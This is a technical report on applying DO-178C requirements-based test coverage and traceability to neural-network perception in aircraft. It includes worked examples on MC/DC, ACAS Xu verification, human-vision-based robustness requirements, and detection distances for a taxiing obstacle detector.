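# Requirements-based test coverage for neural network perception under DO-178C

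## What DO-178C requires of software tests

DO-178C is the main standard aviation authorities use to approve the software in civil aircraft. RTCA, a US standards organisation, completed it in 2011 under the title *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. The standard sets objectives for how developers plan, write, check and control their software, and developers must show evidence for each objective that applies. Much of that evidence comes from tests based on requirements, which are written statements of what the software must do. Requirements-based test coverage is the extent to which the tests exercise all of these requirements.

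This works well when people can write down what a program should do before they program it. It works less well for neural networks that detect obstacles in camera images, because such a network learns from example pictures and its developers may have written only a sentence or two about what it has to find. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between the iterative, data-driven way developers build these systems and the document-centred phases of DO-178C.

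The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), gives it the same standing in Europe. A developer who uses DO-178C for this purpose is expected to satisfy every objective for the software's level.

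Safety engineers assign software a design assurance level (DAL) based on how its failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones, and E for software with no effect on safety. Flight control software is typically Level A (Umer, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, 2025). DO-178C has 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Many of the objectives that apply at Level C but not at D concern detailed design and code, where neural networks fit the standard worst.

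### From system requirement to test

Under DO-178C, developers start from what the aircraft system must do and work out what each piece of code must do. A hypothetical altitude alerter is simple enough to illustrate every step.

| Step | Altitude alerter |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft shall warn the crew when it strays from the selected altitude. |
| High-level requirement | When the altitude signals are valid and the measured altitude differs from the selected altitude by more than 300 feet, the software shall switch the alert on. Otherwise it shall keep the alert off. |
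| Low-level requirement | Set `d` to the absolute difference between the two altitudes, in feet. Set `alert` to true if `valid` is true and `d` is greater than 300; otherwise set it to false. |
| Source code | `alert = false; if (valid && d > 300) alert = true;` |
| Test | Selected altitude 10,000 feet, measured altitude 10,301 feet, signals valid. Expected result: alert on. |

The high-level requirement states what the software must do, and somebody had to choose the 300 feet. The low-level requirement is detailed enough that the programmer has nothing left to choose. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) quotes DO-178C's definition of a low-level requirement as one from which "Source Code can be directly implemented without further information".

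Developers also record links, called traces, between the steps in both directions. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that code that cannot be traced to any requirement may be unnecessary or add unwanted behaviour, and that if a requirement has no code behind it, somebody probably forgot to implement it.

A test case consists of inputs, the conditions of the run and an expected result. DO-178C calls for two sorts of test case. The first, normal-range tests, use inputs that the software should receive in ordinary service. Testers divide the values into equivalence classes, groups that the software should treat alike, and test representatives from each group as well as values at the edges. For the alerter, differences of 100 and 800 feet would represent the two groups, and 300 and 301 feet would check the boundary.

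Robustness tests use abnormal inputs. Suppose a faulty sensor reports an altitude of minus 90,000 feet and marks the signal as valid. Read literally, the high-level requirement makes the software sound the altitude alert, although a message about the sensor would serve the crew better. The tester cannot choose the expected result, because it has to come from a requirement. In *Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C*, Chen (2023) says to add the missing information to the requirements before writing the test. So even with ordinary software, writing tests reveals missing requirements.

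### Covering the requirements and covering the code

DO-178C requires two analyses to determine whether there are enough tests. Requirements coverage analysis checks that each requirement has test cases and that these include both normal-range and robustness tests. Structural coverage analysis then checks how much of the code those tests executed. NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why both are needed. Tests drawn from requirements can show that the software does what was intended, but they are poor at showing that it does nothing else, because code that doesn't implement any requirement may never run during the tests. The tutorial concerns the predecessor DO-178B, but the objectives it discusses keep the same numbers in DO-178C.

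The coverage objectives stand in Table A-7 of the standard's annex.

| Objective in Table A-7 | What the tests must cover | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | High-level requirements | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | Low-level requirements | A, B, C |
| 5 | Code structure, to modified condition/decision coverage | A |
| 6 | Code structure, to decision coverage | A, B |
| 7 | Code structure, to statement coverage | A, B, C |
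| 8 | Code structure, for data coupling and control coupling | A, B, C |

Level D software therefore needs tests for its high-level requirements but no measurement of code coverage. At Level A, objective 9 adds a check on any compiler-generated machine code that does not trace back to the source code. Objective 8 concerns data coupling and control coupling between components. Data coupling means that one component depends on data it does not fully control, as the alerter depends on the altitude sensor's software. Control coupling means that one component influences whether or how another runs.

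The measures in objectives 5 to 7 differ in strictness. In the alerter, for example, the programmer might type "or" where the low-level requirement has "and".

- Statement coverage means that every statement runs at least once. One test does it: signals valid, difference 400 feet, alert expected on. The faulty code passes.
- Decision coverage means that every decision, here the whole expression in the `if`, comes out both true and false. A second test with invalid signals and a difference of 100 feet, alert expected off, completes it. The faulty code passes again.
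- Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, means that the tests also show each condition changing the outcome on its own. That takes three tests: valid and 400 feet (on), valid and 100 feet (off), invalid and 400 feet (off). The faulty code switches the alert on in all three, so two tests fail and the mistake comes to light.

For a decision with *n* independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report two expressions with 36 or more conditions in the Level A software of five avionics units. With 36 independent conditions, MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

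Chen measured statement, decision and MC/DC coverage on a C program called TCAS, which has 12 input variables. After 100 random tests, statement coverage was 91%, decision coverage 63% and MC/DC 43%. After 1,000 tests, they were 99%, 94% and 84%. These figures are a poor guide to the coverage a real project would achieve, because the tests were random rather than requirements-based and some of the program's code is unreachable. They do show why DO-178C requires MC/DC, the strictest of the three, only for Level A software.

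DO-178C does not accept tests written to suit the code, though they would easily raise any of these percentages. Some in the industry thought it allowed them because its definition of a test case mentions exercising "a particular program path". The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022), a paper from a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, says that test cases should come from requirements for software at all levels from A to D. A tester who works from the code tends to take whatever the code does as the correct result, and has no way to notice a requirement that nobody implemented.

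### When all tests pass and some code has not run

Suppose the alerter passes every test, but the coverage tool reports that some lines of code never ran. Those lines silence the alert when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet on its landing approach. *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) gives three possible explanations.

The behaviour may be correct and the requirements incomplete, if pilots want silence on approach but nobody wrote that down. Or the requirements may be right and the software may contain something extra, perhaps left over from an earlier product. The software and requirements may also both be right and the test set incomplete, if a requirement calls for silence on approach but no test put the aircraft on approach.

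The developer writes and tests the missing requirement in the first case, removes the leftover code in the second, and adds the missing test in the third. LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025), from a company that sells coverage tools, describes a fourth case, deactivated code, which is present on purpose but does not run in the configuration under test. Chen also lists defensive code, such as a default branch that should never run, and says the developer must give a reasoned justification for it.

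Ashmore and Banks also note that incomplete code makes a test fail, which prompts an investigation, but incomplete requirements may let every test pass, because no test covers what the requirements omit. In conventional software, unexecuted code is therefore one of the few signs that a requirement is missing. The sign is imperfect, and Ashmore and Banks warn that even full coverage of both requirements and code does not guarantee error-free software. Developers can still act on it, because they can read the unexecuted lines and work out what they were for.

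### A network that detects aircraft

There is far less to read in a neural network, which is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The network takes in a camera image as a grid of numbers. For a detection task, it outputs a set of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects found, usually labeled with a type such as "aircraft". The output for a given image depends on the network's weights, the many numbers by which it multiplies the inputs to each layer.

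Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. They collect images, and people draw a box around every aircraft in each one. These boxes are the image's label, or correct answer. A program runs the network on the images, compares its output with the labels and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how far off the output was. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process over the whole collection many times.

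A network can perform very well on the images it was trained on and badly on new ones, so developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training data to set the weights. They use the validation data to measure how well a trained network performs, and may then change its design and train it again. They use the test data only once, to evaluate the final network when they plan no more changes. Aravantinos and Diehl note that safety engineers tend to use "validation" and "test" the other way round, which can cause confusion when they meet with developers.

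Developers usually freeze a neural network's weights after training, so the network does not learn in flight. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) analyze DO-178C only for frozen networks. On an aircraft, the machine-learnt component consists of the network, the software that prepares its input images, the software that filters its bounding boxes, and the hardware that runs them all.

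Developers also have to specify the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the component must work, such as distance, light, weather and background. An ODD for an aircraft detector might be daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, and other aircraft between 300 metres and 3 kilometres away against sky, sea or land. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the ODD defines the network's input space, and coverage for AI-based functions concerns this domain rather than the code. The ODD determines which images are fair to test on, but a full specification must also state what the component has to achieve on them.

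### Implicit and derived requirements

That other half is often missing. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives an example: a car must identify all stop signs in an urban environment in time to stop comfortably. This is clear enough as a safety requirement for the car, but it does not specify for the network's developers how many metres away a sign may be, or how much of it a branch may hide. The intended use still implies answers, since a sign that the network detects only at 5 metres is no help to a moving car.

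In this report, an implicit requirement is a functional requirement that the intended use implies but nobody has written down. DO-178C has no such category, but it does have derived requirements, which are easy to confuse with implicit ones. Developers write down a derived requirement, and it either does not trace directly to a higher requirement or adds behaviour beyond it. The standard requires developers to pass every derived high-level requirement to the engineers responsible for the system, including those who carry out the safety assessment. Dmitriev and colleagues list this among the objectives that apply even at Level D.

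Writing down an implicit requirement can turn it into a derived one. For example, an aircraft detector's system requirements might call for a warning 15 seconds before a possible collision, at closing speeds of up to 100 metres per second, while its only high-level requirement is "detect aircraft ahead". A developer then writes that the component shall detect an aircraft with a wingspan of 10 metres at a distance of 1,500 metres. The distance traces to the system requirements (15 seconds at 100 metres per second), so it is not derived. The wingspan is the developer's own choice, and it excludes small drones. Because it traces to no system requirement, it is derived, and the safety engineers have to decide whether it is acceptable. If the system requirements had named the smallest aircraft of concern, the developer's sentence would have been an ordinary high-level requirement.

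*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in conventional software. The system was a Level B case study for uncrewed aircraft, with a short list of high-level requirements. The team checked these with a formal model, a mathematical description that a tool can search for contradictions. The search found that the requirements allowed a case in which the software identified a collision threat but commanded no manoeuvre. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should begin, and another gave no order of priority among several threats. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements, each with its rationale. A second search found no further counterexample.

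Requirements coverage analysis does not by itself reveal a derived requirement that nobody documented. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that such a requirement will probably have no tests, and the analysis then has no document to show that tests are missing. In conventional software, code that the tests never execute may still reveal the omission. This does not work for a neural network, because its program has few branches and nearly every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code. Researchers have proposed counting active neurons instead of lines of code, but Ashmore and Banks conclude that such measures do not give the same confidence.

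Before anyone specified a wingspan or a distance, the aircraft detector had one written requirement, "detect aircraft ahead". A reviewer might reject it, since high-level requirements must also be accurate and verifiable under DO-178C. If the reviewer accepts it, the developer can test it with a few dozen pictures of airliners 500 metres away in a clear sky, plus some blank and corrupted images for robustness. These tests cover 100% of the written requirements and very likely execute every line of the network's code. If the developer then writes down ten of the implicit requirements, for smaller aircraft, greater distances, haze and dark terrain, the same tests on the same network cover one requirement out of eleven, or about 9%.

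## Why learned perception cannot be fully specified

Ten more high-level requirements would make the aircraft detector easier to test, but a programmer would still need low-level requirements that specify how to find an aircraft in an image. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers generally cannot write these for such a task. If they could break "recognise obstacles" into smaller problems precise enough to code, they would write the code by hand and not need a neural network. Computer vision engineers tried this for decades, and neural networks then outperformed their programs.

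The difficulty lies in the task rather than in neural networks as such. Engineers could train a network to do the altitude alerter's job, and the low-level requirement specifying 300 feet would be as clear as before. In a perception system, they can specify and code the software that resizes the images and the software that discards overlapping boxes. They cannot do the same for the step in between, which identifies aircraft from pixels.

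### What takes the place of low-level requirements

In conventional development, a programmer writes the code from the low-level requirements and the software architecture. When developers train a network, a deep-learning framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch fills the programmer's role. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore use what the framework needs to produce the network in place of the missing requirements.

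| Conventional development | Development of a neural network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Hand-written code that runs the network, and the weights |
| High-level tests | Validation and test data |
| Low-level tests | None |

The network architecture is the arrangement of the layers. The learning configuration covers everything else that affects training, including the loss, the random seeds and the software versions. The architecture, learning configuration and training data together should determine the trained network uniquely. Aravantinos and Diehl add that nobody should expect such a network to pass every test, because people use networks for functions that cannot be performed perfectly.

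Developers then have to trace these replacements to the high-level requirements, which is difficult for the training data. For example, if a requirement is that the function shall recognise obstacles in an urban context, every training image shows a town and so traces to that same requirement. The trace therefore doesn't show why any particular image was included.

Aravantinos and Diehl add a document between the two, called the domain coverage model. It breaks down the conditions behind a requirement into parts to which developers can trace individual images. For example, "urban" might be divided into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on. Writing down the parts also makes developers settle questions that a single word leaves open, such as whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban. If the network has to output positions, the domain coverage model should also cover the labels,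 so that the pedestrians are not all in the middle of the image.

It is hard to know in advance how fine the parts should be. If half the images trace to "roundabout", the part is too coarse to justify any single image. If "roundabout at dusk in snow" has two images, it is probably too fine, and the developer will never fill all the parts of that size. Aravantinos and Diehl do not put numbers on "too many" and "too few". A project has to set those numbers before it can use the model to plan tests. Although the model stands in for a requirement, they allow developers to revise it after collecting the images. DO-178C requires the final set of documents to be consistent but does not fix the order in which developers produce them.

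They propose a different kind of trace for the architecture and the learning configuration, which developers arrive at by trial and error. Each version should link to the previous one and to a measurement showing that it performs better. They admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the last version and claiming to have got it right the first time.

SAFECOMP 2019, a conference on computer safety, rejected this paper by Aravantinos and Diehl, who printed the anonymous reviews in an appendix. One reviewer liked much of the paper but objected that tracing requirements to training data "does not give any confidence" that the trained network will meet those requirements. Another thought the domain coverage model looked much like an ODD and complained that the paper gave the model only about half a page.

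The first objection is correct and fundamental. A reviewer can compare a conventional low-level requirement with the code and see whether the code does what it should. A trace from 500 images to "haze over sea" shows only that the developer collected those images, and the network may still have learnt little from them.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why training data cannot replace a specification. A specification covers every possible case, including those nobody has photographed, whereas a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative. It may also contain few of the most dangerous situations, because these are often rare. Nor does training count as verification, because it fits the network to the same examples it would be checked against. The domain coverage model can show that the training set has no images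 of haze over sea, but finding out whether the network handles haze requires tests on images not used in training.

### Conventional software and neural networks compared

The loss of low-level requirements also undermines the coverage analyses. Ashmore and Banks list four conditions that make test coverage informative for conventional software, and find that none of them holds for neural networks.

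| Conventional software | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| There is a complete set of requirements. | The problem is open-ended, and no set of requirements is accurate, complete, unambiguous and verifiable. |
| Engineers can break the requirements down step by step. | Some breakdown may be possible, but not to a level that a programmer can code from. |
| Behaviour is closely linked to the structure of the code. | The link between active neurons and behaviour is indirect and poorly understood. |
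| Testers can measure coverage efficiently. | Highly optimised hardware may not give access to individual neurons. |

A missing specification and an unreadable network limit software checking in different ways, and Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure each effect. They assessed the software checking methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, giving more weight to strongly recommended methods and averaging over the standard's four safety levels. When the software was readable but had no specification, 52% of the testing methods remained usable, as did 50% of the verification methods, which include inspections and walkthroughs. When the software had a specification but was unreadable, 97% of the testing methods and 26% of the verification methods remained usable.

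These percentages count methods rather than the faults each would find, and they concern cars. Still, they suggest that testers can work with a network whose internals they cannot interpret, provided that somebody writes down what it should do. Ashmore and Banks think current techniques, including a disciplined approach to writing requirements, can partly meet the aims of requirements-based coverage.

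### A network with seven inputs

Engineers can specify much of what some networks should do. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that works from measurements instead of images. Its developers had produced a lookup table that gives the best advice for each situation, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. ACAS Xu is an exception to Aravantinos and Diehl's argument because the engineers knew the function before training and wanted a network to save memory.

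*Reluplex* (2017) describes the system's seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the system's own aircraft
- the speed of the system's own aircraft
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advice

The system can give five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The researchers reduced the last two inputs to a few fixed values and trained 45 networks, one for each combination of those values. Each network uses the other five inputs to calculate a score for each piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

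Because every input has a meaning, engineers can state a property in mathematical form. Let *R* be the set of inputs in which the intruder is directly ahead within certain limits of distance and speed. The network should never output "clear of conflict" there:

for every input *x* in *R*, score of "clear of conflict" > lowest of the other four scores.

The Reluplex algorithm searches for an input that breaks such a rule. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in *R*, apart from a small risk of rounding errors. Simulation cannot show this because it leaves gaps between the tested points, even with the 1.5 million simulated encounters run in earlier certification work.

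The researchers checked ten properties. Two concerned intruders directly ahead, and both held in all 42 networks to which they applied. Another required that after a weak left turn, with plenty of vertical separation, the network output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. Reluplex found an input that violated this property, and for that input the network disagreed with the lookup table. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which shows that a requirement can be mathematically exact and still not describe the behaviour its writers want.

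MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from a software vendor, gets 186 requirements from the same ten properties by counting each property once per network it applies to. In one failing test, the own aircraft is almost 29 times as fast as a distant intruder, and the network ranks "clear of conflict" as the least likely choice. No line of code implements any of the requirements, but MathWorks records them as implemented on the grounds that the networks are large enough to satisfy them. Even for ACAS Xu, then, engineers can state and check what the networks must do but cannot trace those requirements to code.

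A colour camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels supplies about 6.2 million numbers per image, none of which is a distance or a heading. An aircraft can be brighter or darker than its background, and a few grey pixels may be a distant aircraft in one image and a bird in the next. To write a property like the one for ACAS Xu, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that contain an obstacle. No such definition exists in terms of pixels, and a program that could decide whether an image belongs to the set would itself be an obstacle detector.

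Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, draw a similar contrast between cameras and radar. Engineers can model each step of radar detection from physics and calculate distance from the echo's travel time. With a camera, too much about the light, weather and background is unknown, so they have to train a network and judge its performance statistically. The paper mentions one team that fully verified a vision network, but the method needed a complete model of the world and of how the image forms, which is impractical for a camera looking out of an aircraft. Gariel and colleagues consider a property such as "performs well in any weather" difficult or impossible to specify formally.

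Engineers can still describe the physical scene exactly, for example as "an aircraft with a wingspan of 10 metres at a distance of 1,500 metres". A tester can arrange that scene with a tape measure and a GPS receiver. But engineers lack a way to translate the description into pixels.

### Partial specification

Engineers can also partially specify the network's output. Salay and Czarnecki define a partial specification as a constraint, written in a formal language, that every input-output pair must satisfy. It may allow several outputs for a legal input, whereas a complete specification allows exactly one, but it still applies to images nobody has collected.

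For a detector *F* that answers yes or no to an image *I*, the simplest kind is a necessary condition *C*:

if *F*(*I*) = yes, then *I* satisfies *C*.

For example, a requirement can state that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. A tester who knows the heights of the objects in the images can check this without defining "pedestrian". A detector that labels an 8-foot signpost as a pedestrian fails the check.

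The same approach works for the aircraft detector. Its ODD begins at a distance of 300 metres. If no aircraft of concern has a wingspan or length of more than 80 metres, none can span more than about 15 degrees of the camera's view. A bounding box wider than that is wrong, whatever is inside it, and onboard software could reject it in flight.

Necessary conditions have a serious limitation, however. They only restrict what the detector may report, so a detector that never reports anything satisfies all of them. To catch missed obstacles, engineers need sufficient conditions, which run the other way:

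if *I* satisfies *C*, then *F*(*I*) = yes.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest "two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing" as a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian. A sufficient condition may leave out some pedestrians, such as a person in a wheelchair. But a tester also needs definitions of "leg" and "torso" in pixels, and these are no easier to write than the definition of a pedestrian. They call this the grounding problem and suggest describing shapes with something closer to an image, such as a jointed wire-frame figure, although the best-known method of this type still learns partly from examples.

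A third kind of constraint compares two outputs, so it needs no definitions. Suppose *g* is a change that should not matter, such as moving the whole picture one pixel to the right. A yes-or-no detector should satisfy *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*). If the detector draws boxes, the box should move too, so *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *g*′(*F*(*I*)), where *g*′ moves the box by one pixel. Testers can check this on thousands of images without labelling any. But here too, a detector that misses the aircraft in both pictures passes.

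Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and add a second set of requirements for the data. They also point out that a stricter function is sometimes easier to specify. A car that must avoid obstacles may not need to know which ones are pedestrians, and detecting whether an object is present may be simple enough to program by hand. Programming this by hand is more plausible with a radar or laser scanner, which measures distance, than with a single camera.

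### Human vision as a reference

People have no pixel-level definition of a car, yet they recognise cars through frost, blur and glare. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases requirements on this ability. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's.

This needs a measure of how much an image has changed. The settings of an image-editing program won't do, because the same increase in brightness can rescue a dark picture and ruin a bright one. Hu and colleagues use visual information fidelity (VIF), a standard measure of perceived image quality. It equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the image degrades. They define the visual change, Δᵥ, as follows:

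- Δᵥ = 0 if people cannot see the change, or if it improves the image
- Δᵥ = 1 − VIF otherwise.

Next they measured how much change people tolerate. About 2,000 participants recruited online saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a mask of visual noise, and after each one chose "car" or "not car". The team tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each, and five people judged every image. The threshold for each kind of change is the value of Δᵥ at which people perform significantly worse than they do on the originals.

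For accuracy, the threshold was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and 0.48 for random colour changes. The frost threshold gives a requirement that a program can check: on images with frost up to Δᵥ = 0.84, the network's accuracy shall be no lower than on the original images. Hu and colleagues call this type of requirement correctness-preservation. A second type, prediction-preservation, compares the network's outputs before and after the change and needs no labels.

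A small example from the paper shows how the correctness and prediction requirements differ. ResNet50, a widely used network, correctly classified one of three original images and two of six brightened or darkened versions. Its accuracy was 33% on both sets, so it met the correctness requirement. It kept its original answer on all three of the slightly altered images but on only five of the full six, so it failed the prediction requirement. A poor network can therefore meet the correctness requirement by being equally poor on both sets.

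Hu and colleagues then checked 13 image-classification networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Much of this is due to the strictness of the test. With random noise added, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1%. To pass at the measured level of uncertainty, it would have had to score a full percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which was impossible because it had less than half a point left to gain. The networks tested on ordinary photographs lost about half a point at most. The results were more worrying on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, where one network's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

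The thresholds are specific to the images and the task on which people were tested. For frost, the accuracy threshold was 0.84 on the ordinary photographs and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. An aircraft developer would have to repeat the experiment with pictures of distant aircraft. Hu and colleagues wrote their definitions to include object detection, but they tested only classification.

Even with new experiments, human performance would be the wrong standard in several situations. For example, the aircraft detector must find another aircraft at 1,500 metres to give its warning in time. If haze prevents people from seeing an aircraft at that distance, a requirement based on human vision no longer applies, but the two aircraft can still collide. The developer must then either build a detector that outperforms human vision or exclude such haze from the ODD.

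The experimental task also differs from a pilot's. Participants had a fifth of a second to look, whereas a pilot can look again. But they had only one picture and one question to answer, while a pilot has to search a wide sky for something that may not be there. The method also uses single images, so it cannot cover an aircraft that becomes obvious only because it moves.

Human labellers are also an inconsistent reference. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels agreed with their first. People presumably label aircraft more consistently than web pages, though perhaps not when all they can see is a faint smudge near the horizon.

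### Where the problem stands

Shahbeigi and Hawkins reviewed research on safety requirements for machine learning and concluded that full specification remains impractical. They consider partial specification viable but find it hard to say when one is sufficient. They found few concrete solutions for traceability, and they write that Aravantinos and Diehl's proposal needs more detail before anyone can judge it.

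They suggest attaching a satisfaction argument to each trace, a written explanation of why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. For the aircraft detector, such an argument might link the images of haze over sea to the miss rate measured in those conditions, and that miss rate to the warning time the aircraft needs. This would partly answer the SAFECOMP reviewer, because the confidence would then come from measuring the trained network instead of from the training data.

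Aviation researchers are working on the same problem. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) list open questions, including how to validate that requirements expressed through data capture what people intended. In October 2025, *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, by Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, still counted specifying traceable requirements among the most significant challenges. Standards bodies are preparing separate guidance for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, which *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes as building extensively on DO-178C.

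Some developers have used DO-178C itself. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that researchers have shown machine learning can fit conventional assurance processes up to Level C in selected applications, such as classifying runway signs.

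## Writing a requirement for obstacle size and distance

Engineers can specify an obstacle's size, the distance at which the component must detect it and how soon the crew must hear the alert, even though they cannot define an obstacle in pixels. These values depend on how the aircraft responds to an obstacle, which during taxiing is by stopping.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) hoped to study obstacle detection for aircraft that taxi, take off and land automatically, but the available specifications were insufficient. Their paper, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses freight trains as its example instead. *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms* (Brown, 2025) uses a theoretical system that warns taxiing aircraft of obstacles.

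A similar, constructed example shows where the numbers come from. An aircraft with a forward-facing camera is taxiing towards an obstacle 0.5 metres wide on the taxiway, and a machine-learnt component must warn the pilot in time to stop. The developers start with one written requirement, "detect obstacles".

### From stopping distance to detection distance

The motion figures come from a published design for an emergency braking system, whose camera looks for the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.43 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. With the same figures for an obstacle, the aircraft travels:

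- 15.43 × 3 = 46.3 metres while the pilot reacts
- 15.43² ÷ (2 × 6) = 19.8 metres while it brakes.

The pilot must therefore hear the alert while the obstacle is at least 66.1 metres away. The aircraft covers the 18.9 metres between 85 metres and that point in 1.22 seconds.

Pai takes the figures, and the number of images used for each decision (12), from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The calculation agrees with that number if the camera takes 10 images a second, because it then takes at least 12 in 1.22 seconds. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) sets the same rate as the minimum for a related runway sign detector.

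Any delay between taking an image and sounding the alert uses up part of the 1.22 seconds. The runway sign detector's network has 100 milliseconds to process an image. With that delay, the taxiing aircraft can count on 11 images instead of 12. The sign detector as a whole may take 500 milliseconds, which would leave only 7.

An alert at 50 metres comes too late to help much. The aircraft travels 46.3 of those metres while the pilot reacts, and hits the obstacle at 13.9 metres per second instead of 15.4. A tester should therefore count this alert as a miss, even though the component detected the obstacle. Rounding the required distance down to 66 metres shortens it by only 13 centimetres, but with an alert at that distance the aircraft is still moving at about 1.2 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle.

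The result also depends heavily on how hard the aircraft can brake. Pai's 6 m/s² is a maximum, and a pilot on a wet taxiway may get much less. At 3 m/s² the stopping distance is 86 metres, so the alert would come too late even if the component recognised the obstacle instantly at 85 metres.

### From metres to pixels

The next step is to work out how large the obstacle appears in the image. This takes the camera's focal length expressed in pixels, *f*:

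*f* = (image width in pixels ÷ 2) ÷ tan(field of view ÷ 2)

width in the image = *f* × width of the object ÷ distance.

For a camera with images 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, *f* is 960 ÷ tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels. The obstacle is then 9.8 pixels wide at 85 metres and 12.6 at 66.1 metres. These are best-case figures, since blur and haze reduce the detail in those pixels.

Developers have to find out by testing how many pixels a network needs, but the formula can show when there are too few. Many networks work on a reduced copy of the camera image, and the runway sign detector's network takes images of 128 by 128 pixels. If developers shrank the example camera's images to that width, the obstacle would be 0.7 pixels wide at 85 metres and 0.8 at 66, and more training would not help with an obstacle smaller than a pixel.

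The runway sign detector's requirements have this problem. At system level, it must recognise signs less than 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side. At network level, it must recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. To cover that angle, the camera needs a field of view of at least 40 degrees, which in a square image of 128 pixels gives a focal length of 176 pixels. A sign 1 metre high would be 2.3 pixels high at 75 metres and would reach 10 pixels only at about 18 metres. The two requirements are consistent only if the sign is more than 4 metres high.

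Dmitriev and colleagues say they chose the system-level numbers arbitrarily, so the mismatch does no harm in their study. In a real project, it could let the network meet its requirement while the system failed its own. A follow-up paper, *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), kept the functional requirements but called for images taken from only 10 to 16 metres away. At those distances a 1-metre sign is 11 to 18 pixels high, which suits the network, but tests on such images don't show how it would perform on signs at 75 metres.

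Suppose tests show that the taxiing aircraft's network needs the obstacle to be 20 pixels wide. The developers could fit a narrower lens, but to get 20 pixels at 85 metres, they would have to reduce the field of view from 60 degrees to about 32. The strip of ground visible at 66 metres would shrink from 76 metres across to 37, so the camera would see less of what lies around a bend or at a junction.

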